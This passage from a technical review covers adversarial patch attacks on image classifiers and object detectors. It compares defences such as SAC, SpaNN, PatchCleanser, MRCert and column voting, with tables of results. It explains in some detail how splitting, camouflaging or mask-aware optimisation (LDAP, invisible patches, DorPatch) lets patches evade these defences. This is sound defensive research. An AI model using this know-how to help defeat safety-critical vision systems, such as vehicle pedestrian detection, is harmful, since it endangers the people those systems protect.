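where M is the set of pixels marked by the network, d is the number of pixels on which M and C differ, and γ is a tolerance. If the true patch is a square of one of these widths and the network's errors are within the tolerance, the completed mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch.

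The comparison uses every marked pixel in the image, including those on other patches. Writing |M| for the number of marked pixels and |M ∩ C| for the number inside the square, the left side becomes

(|M| + s² − 2|M ∩ C|) / s²

The ratio is less than 1 only if the square contains more than half of all the marked pixels. The tolerance has to be less than 1, because the ratio is exactly 1 for every square when nothing is marked, and a tolerance of 1 or more would make SAC black out every clean image. If two equal patches are far apart, no square contains more than half of the marked pixels, even when the network has marked both perfectly, so shape completion as Liu and colleagues define it would add nothing. With one large patch and one small one far away, it could complete only the large one.

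SAC still offers some protection despite this weakness. The segmentation network can mark any number of regions, and when the patch shape is unknown, SAC blacks out everything the network marked as well as any completed squares. In tests with adaptive attacks, shape completion added 2.1 to 3.5 points of mAP on COCO and 3.8 to 6.7 points on xView, a collection of aerial images. SAC would lose roughly this much against well-separated patches if the network marked each one as well as it marks a single patch, though small patches may well be harder to mark.

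### An early test of small, camouflaged patches

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, designed an attack called LDAP to avoid a patch detector. It starts with ten rectangles and optimises their positions, sizes and contents together. It penalises total area and large changes to the original pixels, so each patch keeps some of the texture beneath it. Some rectangles shrink to nothing during optimisation. The rest usually stayed separate, which Zhu and colleagues took as a sign that spreading patches out reduces the area needed more than giving them complex shapes does.

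The table compares LDAP with attacks that put one, two, four or seven patches in fixed places to hide people in 1,454 COCO photographs. The first number in each cell is the patch area needed, as a percentage of the object's area. The second is the patch detector's accuracy in per cent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| Patches on the object | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
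| One, in the centre | 18.6 / 87.5 | 21.0 / 88.9 | 7.2 / 78.4 | 8.2 / 75.0 |
| Two, upper and lower | 14.7 / 88.6 | 16.6 / 91.2 | 8.9 / 86.8 | 8.4 / 78.0 |
| Two, left and right | 18.4 / 89.7 | 19.9 / 91.6 | 9.0 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 78.6 |
| Four, one per quarter | 12.8 / 91.0 | 15.8 / 92.4 | 9.6 / 93.4 | 7.0 / 83.2 |
| Seven, on parts of the body | 10.1 / 89.8 | 11.4 / 91.4 | 8.6 / 92.0 | 5.7 / 85.3 |
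| LDAP, up to ten | 9.4 / 73.1 | 9.7 / 71.1 | 6.4 / 76.6 | 5.6 / 62.5 |

Except on SSD, the attacks with four or seven patches needed less area than the single patch, but all the fixed multi-patch attacks were easier to detect. They were also easier to detect in almost all of Zhu and colleagues' other tests, which included shifting an object's box instead of hiding the object, and attacking cars in driving videos. Across all of them, the patch detector was more accurate against the multi-patch attack than against the single central patch in 55 of 56 comparisons.

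Some of the attacks differed in what they optimised as well as in the number of patches, but the left-and-right pair and the set of four used the same method. Going from two patches to four reduced the area needed on three of the four models and made the attack easier to detect on all four.

The patch detector was a ResNet-18 classifier that labelled whole images as attacked or clean. Zhu and colleagues appear to have trained a separate one for each attack, since they refer to "corresponding" patch detectors. For COCO, each was trained on 500 attacked images and the 500 clean originals. LDAP was therefore harder to detect even for a network trained on hundreds of examples of it. But the results do not show how well a patch detector trained on single patches would recognise several.

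LDAP changed size, position and texture together, so division alone does not explain why it was hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues separated some of these effects. On Faster R-CNN, the patch detector's accuracy was 73.4% against full LDAP, 85.3% when they kept LDAP's regions but stopped matching the texture, and 81.8% when they matched the texture but used one patch in a fixed position. On SSD, the corresponding figures were 76.6%, 88.8% and 79.3%. On both models, small, well-placed patches without camouflage were easier to detect than a single camouflaged patch. On SSD, they were also easier to detect than the ordinary single patch in the table, for which the detector's accuracy was 78.4%.

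With texture matching, more rectangles did help a little. Raising the starting number from five to ten reduced the area needed on Faster R-CNN from 15.8% to 9.4% of the object, and lowered the patch detector's accuracy from 76.6% to 73.1%. Raising it further to fifteen changed both by less than one percentage point. LDAP is now mainly of historical interest. It optimised its patches separately for each digital image, and the patch detector was a small network trained on few examples.

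### Many thresholds instead of one

Themis and Jedi each use a threshold to determine what counts as suspicious. Byrd Victorica and colleagues showed why a single threshold is unreliable. They counted highly active neurons and high-entropy regions in ImageNet photographs at many thresholds, and the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped at some thresholds but differed clearly at others. An attacker who knows the threshold can also adjust a patch to look normal at that value.

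The patch detector SpaNN adds up the activations in an early layer of the attacked model to make a single map, then applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the map's maximum in steps of 5%. At each threshold, the DBSCAN algorithm groups neighbouring active neurons into clusters and discards very small groups. SpaNN records the number of active neurons, the number of clusters, the average distance between neurons within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network then uses these four quantities from all 20 thresholds to classify the image as attacked or not.

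This procedure does not require the active neurons to form one cluster. Two patches produce different counts from one, but the counts still change differently from those of a clean image as the threshold rises. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the small network only on single-patch attacks, so the tests with two and four patches checked whether it generalised to more patches.

### How the patch detectors compared

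The comparison covered four image datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy on equal numbers of clean images and effective attacks, meaning attacks that fooled the undefended model. Guessing would score 50%.

| Images | Patches | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard | SpaNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 | 96.6 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 | 97.3 |
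| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 75.9 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 69.2 | 62.0 | 93.4 | 99.8 |
| INRIA | 1 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 90.2 |
| INRIA | 2 | 92.6 | 62.3 | 70.5 | 95.1 |
| VOC 2007 | 1 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 56.7 | 86.1 |
| VOC 2007 | 2 | 83.5 | 62.3 | 65.1 | 91.2 |

Only Jedi got worse on all four datasets as the number of patches increased. Themis lost most of its advantage over guessing on ImageNet but improved on the two object-detection datasets, INRIA and VOC. NAPGuard improved on all four, though it started low, and SpaNN stayed level or improved.

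The INRIA and VOC tests kept the total patch area fixed, so their results show the effect of dividing that area into more patches. On ImageNet, each extra patch seems to have added area, so those figures combine the effect of more patches with that of more area. Both may have helped NAPGuard.

A likelier cause of Themis's drop on ImageNet than poor tuning is that it covers one candidate at a time, though Byrd Victorica and colleagues did not test this explanation. On ImageNet, a single optimised patch fooled the model on about nine images in ten, so covering one of four patches would often leave the prediction wrong. The patch was weak on INRIA, where one copy worked on only 22.9% of the images and two smaller copies on 21.5%, so covering either copy could easily change the result. Poor tuning is probably not the explanation, because Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried values from 5% to 95%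 for both of Themis's thresholds and reported the best result. They also used a more generous rule than the original, raising an alarm if covering any candidate changed the prediction.

The INRIA figures for effective attacks come from about sixty attacked images for each number of patches, so a difference of five points could be due to chance. The VOC set has more than 1,200 for each and shows the same trend. Themis also did better against attacks that had failed to fool the model, going from 81.8% to 90.5% on INRIA.

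SpaNN also detected more of the failed single-patch attacks on ImageNet, scoring 96.4%, compared with 59.2% for Themis and 49.8% for Jedi. Byrd Victorica and colleagues had adapted Themis and Jedi to raise an alarm when covering a suspicious region changed the model's prediction. If a patch had no effect, covering it usually doesn't change the prediction. A security team may still want to know about failed attacks.

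SpaNN had some advantages in this comparison because Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it separately for each collection, and on ImageNet the training and test patches came from the same attack method. They therefore also trained SpaNN on one ready-made patch and tested it on another, the electric guitar patch described earlier. SpaNN still did well with one, two or four copies and usually beat NAPGuard, though NAPGuard came close with four copies on ImageNet. The copies shrank as their number rose, so NAPGuard's good results with several patches do not seem to depend entirely on added area.

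Results from a version of SpaNN trained without any patches suggest why the range of thresholds matters. Its small network learned to separate clean images from random numbers. With only four thresholds, its accuracy on all CIFAR-10 attacks fell from 87.4% with one patch to 74.2% with four patches. With ten thresholds, accuracy rose from 98.3% to 99.8% over the same increase in patches. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds, but not with the number of patches.

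### What the adaptive test leaves open

In the adaptive test, the attacker optimised a patch both to hide people and to lower SpaNN's score. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven weightings of these goals and trained five patches for each. As the patches became better at avoiding SpaNN, they became worse at hiding people, and their effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The patches also avoided Themis and Jedi, although the attacker had not optimised against either. NAPGuard kept detecting the patches until the attacker put 95% of the weight on avoiding SpaNN, when its detection rate fell sharply.

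These were all single patches, so the test supports SpaNN's resistance to a single adaptive patch and its ability to detect ordinary multi-patch attacks, but not its resistance to several patches optimised together against it. An attacker using several patches would have more freedom, because each patch could contribute a small part of the effect and the optimisation could make the clusters look more like those in a clean image. The attack might still fail, since the patches together would have to activate the model strongly enough to fool it.

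SpaNN also does less than Themis, Jedi or SAC are designed to do. It detects whether an image contains an attack, but does not locate the patches or recover the right prediction. If SpaNN flags an image from a vehicle's camera, the vehicle still needs some other way to detect a pedestrian hidden by the attack.

### Patch size in the 2025 benchmark

In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues varied the size of single patches. They found that defences located larger patches more accurately, but the object detectors performed worse after the defence. A larger patch does more damage, both by misleading the model and by covering the person. Blacking out the patch does not restore what it covered, even when the defence locates it perfectly.

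They also compared two ways of averaging the overlap between a defence's mask and the true patch. One pools the pixels from all images, which gives large patches more weight. The other calculates the overlap for each image and then averages the results, which gives every image equal weight. SAC and NAPGuard scored higher on the pooled measure, as expected if they miss more of the small patches. PAD, which looks for regions that do not fit their surroundings, scored lower on the pooled measure. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD often marked large areas of background as patch, so its problem was covering too much.

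In the smaller comparison by number of patches, none of the three patch detectors also covered in this section collapses. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, three patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, three patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 36.5 |
| SAC | 61.9 | 57.3 | 67.4 | 61.4 |
| Jedi | 68.4 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
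| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 81.4 |

AP fell by 3.5 to 6.0 points with a defence and by 5.1 to 7.2 points without one, so most of the decline seems to come from the extra harm the patches do rather than from defences failing to find them. This fits the limited role of shape completion in SAC. Jedi looks better here than in the results of Byrd Victorica and colleagues, but the tests measured different things, and Jedi can improve the average result without fully undoing an attack. The benchmark did not include Themis or SpaNN.

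### Avoiding detection with a single patch

An attacker can make a patch hard to find without dividing it. Naturalistic patches resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds, GNAP and DM-NAP, and found that most defences helped little. SAC's mask overlapped the true patch by only 0.07% for GNAP and 1.32% for DM-NAP, compared with 20.92% for an older patch with a conspicuous pattern. SAC barely changed AP for the naturalistic patches but raised it by 18.5 points for the older one. NAPGuard, a defence designed for naturalistic patches, raised AP by 7.8 points for GNAP, 2.8 for DM-NAP and 40.5 for the older patch.

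These patches were also much weaker. With no defence, AP for people was 73.5 under GNAP and 71.2 under DM-NAP, but 33.9 under the older patch. The attacker gives up some effect for a more ordinary appearance, and may also give up some effect when dividing an attack into smaller pieces.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency detail between naturalistic patches and other patches, although a lack of such detail is a common explanation for why naturalistic patches are hard to detect. The two groups did differ in a statistical comparison of overall appearance, and the researchers concluded that defences fail because their training examples cover too narrow a range of patches. Retraining on a wider range supported this. AP under DM-NAP rose from 68.5 to 76.5 with SAC and from 71.4 to 85.7 with NAPGuard. On a patch not in the new training set, SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3,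 but another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. Adding divided patches to the training set might help in a similar way, but this experiment did not test it.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made a patch that people can hardly see. This stretches the usual definition of a patch, which requires it to be visible, but the attack still changes only one bounded region. It selects a region that is important to the model's prediction and has enough texture to hide changes. It then alters brightness while keeping the basic colours, and penalises changes where people would notice them. In a study, 28 participants picked out the altered image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for a simpler attack that limits how much each pixel can change.

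The invisible patch covered 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, far more than most of the small patches in this section. Even so, 78.6% of attacks produced the attacker's chosen label after Jedi processed the image, and 100% did after SAC. For the 2017 patch by Brown and colleagues, the rates were 46.8% after Jedi and 2.7% after SAC. The invisible patch's success rates against four other defences ranged from 89.8% to 99.8%. Dutta and Zhang had optimised the patches only against the classifier, so getting past these defences did not require an adaptive attack.

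SAC's failure fits an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues, who trained SAC on patches with no limit on pixel changes and found that it gave less protection as the changes became fainter. The invisible patch attack normally needs access to the model and optimises a new pattern for every image, although printed versions still succeeded in about 70% of trials.

Camouflaging several small patches this way could be difficult. Dutta and Zhang found that larger patches were more effective and less visible, because the attack could spread its changes over more pixels. Dividing a patch need not reduce the total number of pixels, but each piece would have less room for a coherent pattern, and some pieces might land on plain surfaces where changes show. LDAP shows that small patches can be camouflaged, at least digitally and against a simple patch detector. Neither study compared one camouflaged patch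 with several made by the same method and covering the same total area.

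## Covering every patch: why the number of patches matters to certified defences

Camouflaging a patch does not help against a masking defence, because the defence covers one part of the image after another without needing to recognise the patch. For this to work, at least one mask must cover the whole patch, and the attacked model must still recognise the object from what the mask leaves visible. Both conditions are harder to meet with several patches, because the masks have to cover all of them at once and so hide more of the object.

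The model may fail to recognise a masked object even when the image contains no patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser, a masking defence that many later ones build on, to photographs of German traffic signs. Against one patch covering 2.4% of the picture, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the test images with one network and 4.8% with another, because networks trained in the usual way misclassified masked signs. Training that prepared the networks for masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced accuracy on signs without a patch by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

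Object size matters too, because a single patch can completely hide a small object. Xiang and colleagues found that their defence, PatchCleanser, generally certified a larger share of images with large objects than of images with small ones. It certified every test image in some ImageNet classes, but only 4% in others.

### How two rounds of masking give a guarantee

PatchCleanser needs an upper limit on the size of the patch. It then lays out a grid of square masks, by default six positions across and six down, so that any patch within the limit fits completely under at least one mask. If the image is n pixels wide, the patch is p pixels wide and there are k positions in each direction, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the width m of each mask are

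s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. Counting from 0, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63. A patch that sticks out past its right edge must begin at pixel 33 or later, and the second mask begins at pixel 33.

In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask in a different position. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Suppose a patch makes the classifier mistake a dog for a cat. The classifier will probably label the copy whose mask hides the patch "dog" and most of the others "cat". PatchCleanser then takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If the classifier gives that same minority label every time, PatchCleanser returns it. If this happens for none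 of the copies, PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

The proof depends on what Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness, meaning the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser could then go wrong in only three ways, and this condition rules out each one. First, all 36 labels could agree on a wrong answer, but the copy with the patch hidden gets the right label. Second, a wrong minority label could pass the second round only if every label there matched it, but one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. Third, PatchCleanser could fall back on a wrong majority, but then the right label would be in the minority, and the copy with the patch hidden would already have passed the second round.

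This argument holds for any patch pattern, so a researcher can certify an image without running an attack. The check runs the classifier 666 times per image, once for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against one square patch covering 2% of the image. It classified 83.9% of clean images correctly.

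Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and real attacks often do less damage than the proof allows. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser certified 63.6%, but it classified 77.2% correctly under one attack and 69.9% under a stronger version that tried more positions. Xiang and colleagues optimised these patches against the undefended classifier. An attack designed against PatchCleanser itself might do more damage, but no single patch within the size limit could push accuracy below 63.6%. A lower certified figure for several patches therefore means a weaker guarantee, but does not by itself show that an attack would succeed.

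### Extending the proof to several patches

The guarantee for one patch does not apply if an image has two patches that no single mask can cover. As with Themis, covering one patch leaves the other visible. If either patch alone makes the classifier output "cat", all 36 labels can be "cat", and PatchCleanser returns "cat" without starting the second round. DorPatch, described in the next section, is designed to produce this kind of result. If the attack works only when both patches are visible, PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but this is no longer guaranteed.

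Xiang and colleagues restore PatchCleanser's guarantee against K patches by replacing single masks with every possible combination of K masks, at least one of which hides all the patches. The rest of the proof is the same, with "combination" in place of "mask". The second round adds another combination, so the classifier must correctly label the clean image under every set of 2K masks. The table shows how the work grows as K increases, for 36 mask positions.

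| Patches | Combinations of masks | Pairs of combinations | Different masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 630 | 666 |
| 2 | 630 | about 198,000 | about 66,700 |
| 3 | 7,140 | about 25.5 million | about 2.39 million |

A direct two-round check runs the classifier once for each pair of mask combinations, but many pairs hide the same parts of the image. For example, masks 1 and 2 followed by masks 3 and 4 give the same masked image as masks 1 and 3 followed by masks 2 and 4. The last column counts each masked image once, so it gives the number of runs for a program that reuses its results.

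Running time grows with these counts. On the graphics card that Xiang and colleagues used, the undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image, and PatchCleanser took about 0.7 seconds with 36 masks. At the same speed, by a rough estimate, the first round against two patches would take about 10 seconds, even for an ordinary photograph. Certifying one image would take about 19 minutes for two patches and 11 hours for three. Running several copies in parallel would shorten these times, as would stopping at the first wrong label, since one wrong label rules out a certificate.

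Everyday use can take less computation than certification. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant that compares masks with conflicting labels in pairs. The classifier labels a copy of the image with both masks applied, and the variant discards the mask whose label does not match the result. Each mask enters as a challenger at most once, so the two-patch version needs at most 1,260 classifier runs per image. The variant keeps the same guarantee but makes more mistakes on clean images.

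### What a second patch costs in accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested the two-patch version on 500 random images from each of three collections, including ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Images | One 1% square | One 2% square | Two 1% squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 96.6 | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet | 68.2 | 63.2 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 91.2 | 76.6 |

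Doubling the area of a single patch lowered certified accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. Splitting the larger patch into two with the same total area lowered it by a further 6 to 17 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. On ImageNette, it was 99.2% with the defence against one 2% square and 98.8% with the two-patch defence.

The likely reason is that masks do not shrink in proportion to the patches. With 36 mask positions on a 224-pixel image, the formula above gives masks 64 pixels wide for a 2% square patch. The proof uses two of these masks, which hide up to 16% of the picture. If the same area is split into two 1% squares, each about 22 pixels wide, the proof uses four 55-pixel masks, which hide up to 24%. If it is split into four 16-pixel squares, the proof uses eight 50-pixel masks, which hide up to 40%. Even a single-pixel patch would need a mask 38 pixels wide. Xiang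 and colleagues do not report how many positions they used in the two-patch test, so these figures illustrate the effect rather than reconstruct the experiment.

A finer grid would reduce the hidden area. If masks could start at every pixel, each could be the same size as a patch, and the masks used in the proof would never hide more than twice the patch budget, however many patches it was split into. But a 16-pixel mask has 43,681 possible positions on such an image, and eight of them can be chosen in more than 10³² ways. A defender can therefore hide less of the object only by running the classifier many more times.

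Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert for images that may already contain a patch when the camera delivers them. Certificates normally start from a clean image. To certify the answer for an image that already has a patch, the defence has to allow for another patch anywhere, so its guarantee must cover two patches relative to the clean original. MRCert's strictest test requires the correct label under every combination of four masks, which is also PatchCleanser's condition for two patches.

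The table compares these results with the one-patch results of PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser. Both defences used the same underlying vision transformer. The figures are certified accuracy in per cent.

| Images | One patch, 16 pixels wide | One patch, 32 pixels wide | Two patches, 16 pixels wide | Two patches, 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.5 | 53.4 | 38.7 | 15.6 |
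| ImageNette | 97.2 | 93.7 | 87.4 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 28.2 |

Certified accuracy was lower against two 16-pixel square patches than against one 32-pixel square patch on all three datasets, even though the two smaller patches cover half the area. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT, a defence based on voting, could certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide or larger.

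Computing time was less of an obstacle than the rough calculation above suggests. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image. For two small patches, the main difficulty seems to be recognising an object behind four masks.

### Counting votes

Some certified defences show the classifier many small views of an image and let the views vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use one narrow column of the image at a time and blank out the rest. The column starts at each pixel position in turn and wraps around at the edge, so an image 32 pixels wide gives 32 votes. A patch can affect only the columns that overlap it. If the patch is m pixels wide and the columns are s pixels wide, the number of affected votes is

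m + s − 1

An attacker can move each of these votes from the leading label to the runner-up, and each move narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe if the leading label is ahead by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes. With 4-pixel columns, Levine and Feizi certified 57.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a single 5×5-pixel patch and classified 83.9% of clean images correctly.

The theorems cover a single square patch, but the same counting extends to several. In an image 32 pixels wide, with columns 4 pixels wide, one patch 4 pixels square touches 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 32 votes, so a lead of 15 is enough. Four patches 2 pixels square have the same total area, and each touches 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 votes. If the horizontal gaps between them are at least three pixels, they touch 20 different votes. The rule would then require a lead of more than 40, which is impossible with 32 votes. More precise counting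 would not help, because an attacker who controls 20 of 32 votes has a majority.

The arrangement of the patches matters as well as their number. If the four small patches are directly above one another, they all touch the same five votes, fewer than the single patch does. But a certificate has to hold for the worst arrangement, so the defender cannot rely on the patches being lined up this way.

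More generally, dividing a square m pixels wide into n equal squares lets an attacker affect up to

√n · m + n(s − 1)

votes, as long as the image is wide enough to keep them apart. The second term comes from the width of the columns and grows with every extra patch. Columns one pixel wide would remove it. The four small patches would then touch only eight votes, and a lead of 17 would be enough. But a narrow column contains less information. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 tests against one 5-pixel patch, one-pixel columns gave a clean accuracy of 72.6% and a certified accuracy of 51.1%, both lower than with 4-pixel columns.

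Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks in place of columns, with similar results. A block can take 1,024 positions on a 32-pixel image, and a patch m pixels wide affects (m + s − 1)² of them, where s is the block's width. With blocks 12 pixels wide, one 4-pixel patch affects 225 votes, while four 2-pixel patches can affect 676, again a majority.

Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, include the extreme case in which a patch is divided into single pixels. Column voting certified 52.8% of images against changes to 25 pixels in one 5-by-5 square. An earlier method, which votes on random sets of pixels, certified at most 8.0% against changes to any 25 pixels in the image. The two methods differ in more than the assumed attack, so the gap only roughly indicates how much stronger the guarantee can be when the changed pixels are known to be next to one another.

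A defender can also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CostCert, which guarantees only that the right label is among the top k answers. It calculates the smallest number of extra votes that would push the right label out of the top k, and checks whether an attacker controls that many.

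In the example with four patches, suppose all 12 untouched votes go to the right label. An attacker with 20 votes can put one wrong label ahead of it, but would need 24 to tie two wrong labels with it. The right label is therefore sure to stay in the top two. CostCert's proof assumes one patch, so this is another case of extending it by counting votes. This guarantee is useful for a shopping app that shows several matches, but less useful for a vehicle that has to act on one answer.

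### Treating several patches as one region

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits how far a patch's influence can spread inside the network. Each feature in the last layer of ResNet-50 depends on an area 483 pixels wide, which is wider than a 224-pixel image. In the paper's ImageNet test, a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong local predictions, each based on one feature, from 59.9% to 84.4%. The final prediction was wrong for 99.9% of images.

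PatchGuard uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small area of the image, for example 17 pixels wide. A patch then affects only a few features and has to give them very large values to change the result. PatchGuard looks for a window of neighbouring features with unusually strong evidence for one label, and leaves that window out when it adds up the evidence.

One window is enough for one patch because the affected features are next to one another. Separate patches affect features in separate places, and more features in total. A patch p pixels wide can overlap a 17-pixel-wide area in (p + 16)² positions. That is 2,304 positions for one 32-pixel patch and 4,096 for four 16-pixel patches, so dividing the patch can affect up to 1.8 times as many features.

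A defender can keep the one-patch proof by treating all the patches as a single region large enough to contain them. A guarantee against a square covers any shape that fits inside it, including a set of separate patches. However, fewer images can be certified against a larger region. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against one square 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, half the width of the picture.

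The first figure is almost the same as the 45.8% for two separate 1% squares anywhere in the image. A defence that assumes one large region may therefore be the better choice if all the patches have to fit on one small object, such as a distant road sign. It covers any number of patches on that object and needs only 36 masks in the first round. It fails when the patches are far apart, because a square that contains patches in opposite corners fills the whole image, and covering it leaves the classifier nothing to recognise.

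Certified accuracy also falls when a defence assumes less about the shape of a patch. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, from a thin line across the whole picture to a compact square. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% for a 1% square to 49.8%, nearly as low as for two squares.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) applies masking to object detectors. It is meant to cover a whole patch without any information about the patch's shape, size or location. For each object it certifies, it guarantees that the detector will find the object despite any white-box adaptive attack within the threat model. Not needing the patch's size helps when several patches form a region of unknown extent. But at least one masked copy of the image must still be free of every patch and show enough of the object to be detected.

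### Raising an alarm without correcting the answer

Certified detection, which guarantees only a warning, needs fewer masks than certified recovery. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every combination of K masks. If an attacker adds K patches and changes the label, one of those combinations covers all the patches and restores the correct label. The disagreement between the masked and unmasked labels triggers the warning, so detection needs no second round of masking. Zhou and colleagues give the same count for two patches, with two masks for detection and four for recovery.

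With 36 mask positions, the detection check for two patches needs fewer than 700 masked images, compared with about 66,700 for recovery. The detection check also hides less of the object. For two square patches that each cover 1% of the picture, the masks cover up to 12% of the picture instead of 24%.

Minority Reports, an early defence of this kind, slides one mask across the image and has the classifier make a prediction at every position. According to *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023), the mask is two pixels wider than the largest expected patch. For a 5-pixel patch on an image 32 pixels square, that means 26 × 26 = 676 predictions. A version for two patches would have to try about 228,000 pairs of positions. The strict rule accepts an answer only if all the predictions agree, but in practice Minority Reports tolerates some outliers, which reduces false alarms but lets some attacks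 through.

Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports with the same masks as PatchCleanser. At its best setting, it certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against one 2% patch, about 12 percentage points more than PatchCleanser, though its guarantee is weaker. They also point out that an attacker can set off the alarm to stop the system from giving any answer. A driver-assistance system can then hand control back to a person, but a driverless car needs another way to continue safely.

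A vision transformer divides an image into tokens. PatchCensor blocks a group of them from influencing the others and checks whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues used it to certify 67.1% of ImageNet images against one patch covering 2% of the image, without retraining the model. Dividing the patch into smaller ones would make certification harder too. With tokens 16 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch not aligned with the grid touches up to nine tokens, while four 16-pixel patches can touch 16. The defence would also have to test combinations of separate groups.

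### Certified defences since 2025

Recent work still focuses on one patch, although MRCert reports figures for two. *CertMask* reports one of the highest results for a single patch, certifying 75.5% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with a single round in which several masks, six by default, cover each possible patch position. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label.

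The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because the proofs in *CertMask* show only that enough masks cover the patch, whereas PatchCleanser's proof includes the choice between conflicting labels. An attacker can influence every copy in which the patch is visible, and might make a wrong label appear exactly six times as well. Coverage alone does not rule this out. Two distant patches would cause a further problem, because the masks that hide one would leave the other visible.

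*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certified defences to models that list everything in a picture. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and protects it with an existing defence. With PatchCleanser as that defence, it reached an average precision of 85.3% on clean COCO photographs and a guaranteed 44.9% under attack. The basic method can handle several patches if the existing defence can.

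Jacob and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee against attackers limited to one patch, based on where each label is vulnerable. Suppose a patch can make the model miss a dog only when placed on the left side of a picture, and miss a car only when placed on the right. One patch can remove either label but not both, so the model is certain to report at least one. With two patches, an attacker could remove both.

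## When patches keep working after some are covered

A certified defence gives no guarantee against more patches than its proof allows for, but such an attack can still fail. Suppose ten small patches each add one unit of evidence for the label "cat", and the classifier needs all ten units to output "cat" instead of "dog". Hiding any one patch then restores "dog". If the classifier needs only seven units, a mask has to hide four patches, and the attacker can space the patches so that no mask hides that many.

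The ten patches could be equally spread out in both cases, so an attack can be spread out and still fail when some patches are covered. An attack does need some spread to survive, because a mask can hide a compact patch completely. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed an attack with both properties and compared it with one that is only spread out.

### How the attack survives a mask

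The 2017 patch by Brown et al. worked in new scenes because they optimised it over many scenes at once. He et al. applied the same idea to masking. They hid random parts of the attacked image during optimisation and adjusted the patches until the classifier still gave the wrong label. No single patch can be essential, because each is hidden in some of the masked images. Two further terms in the optimisation favour changes that are evenly spread and blend into the image.

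He and colleagues tested the attack mainly against PatchCleanser. Let F be the classifier, x′ the attacked image, and x′ ⊙ m the copy in which mask m hides part of it. PatchCleanser returns a wrong label t after its first round if

F(x′ ⊙ m) = t for every mask m

He and colleagues call a wrong answer certified if the label also stays the same under every pair of masks:

F(x′ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = t for every m₁ and m₂

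The second condition is harder to meet because two masks can hide twice as much of the patch. Both conditions require the same wrong label every time, so even an attacker who would accept any error has to settle on one wrong label.

In DorPatch's threat model, the attacker knows the classifier but nothing about the defence. The attack indeed uses none of PatchCleanser's settings, but it hides square areas during optimisation, which clearly prepares the patches for a masking defence. DorPatch is therefore closer to an adaptive attack than its threat model suggests.

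### Results against PatchCleanser

He and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. They used ResNet models published by PatchCleanser's developers, who had trained them on partly covered pictures to make them better at recognising masked objects.

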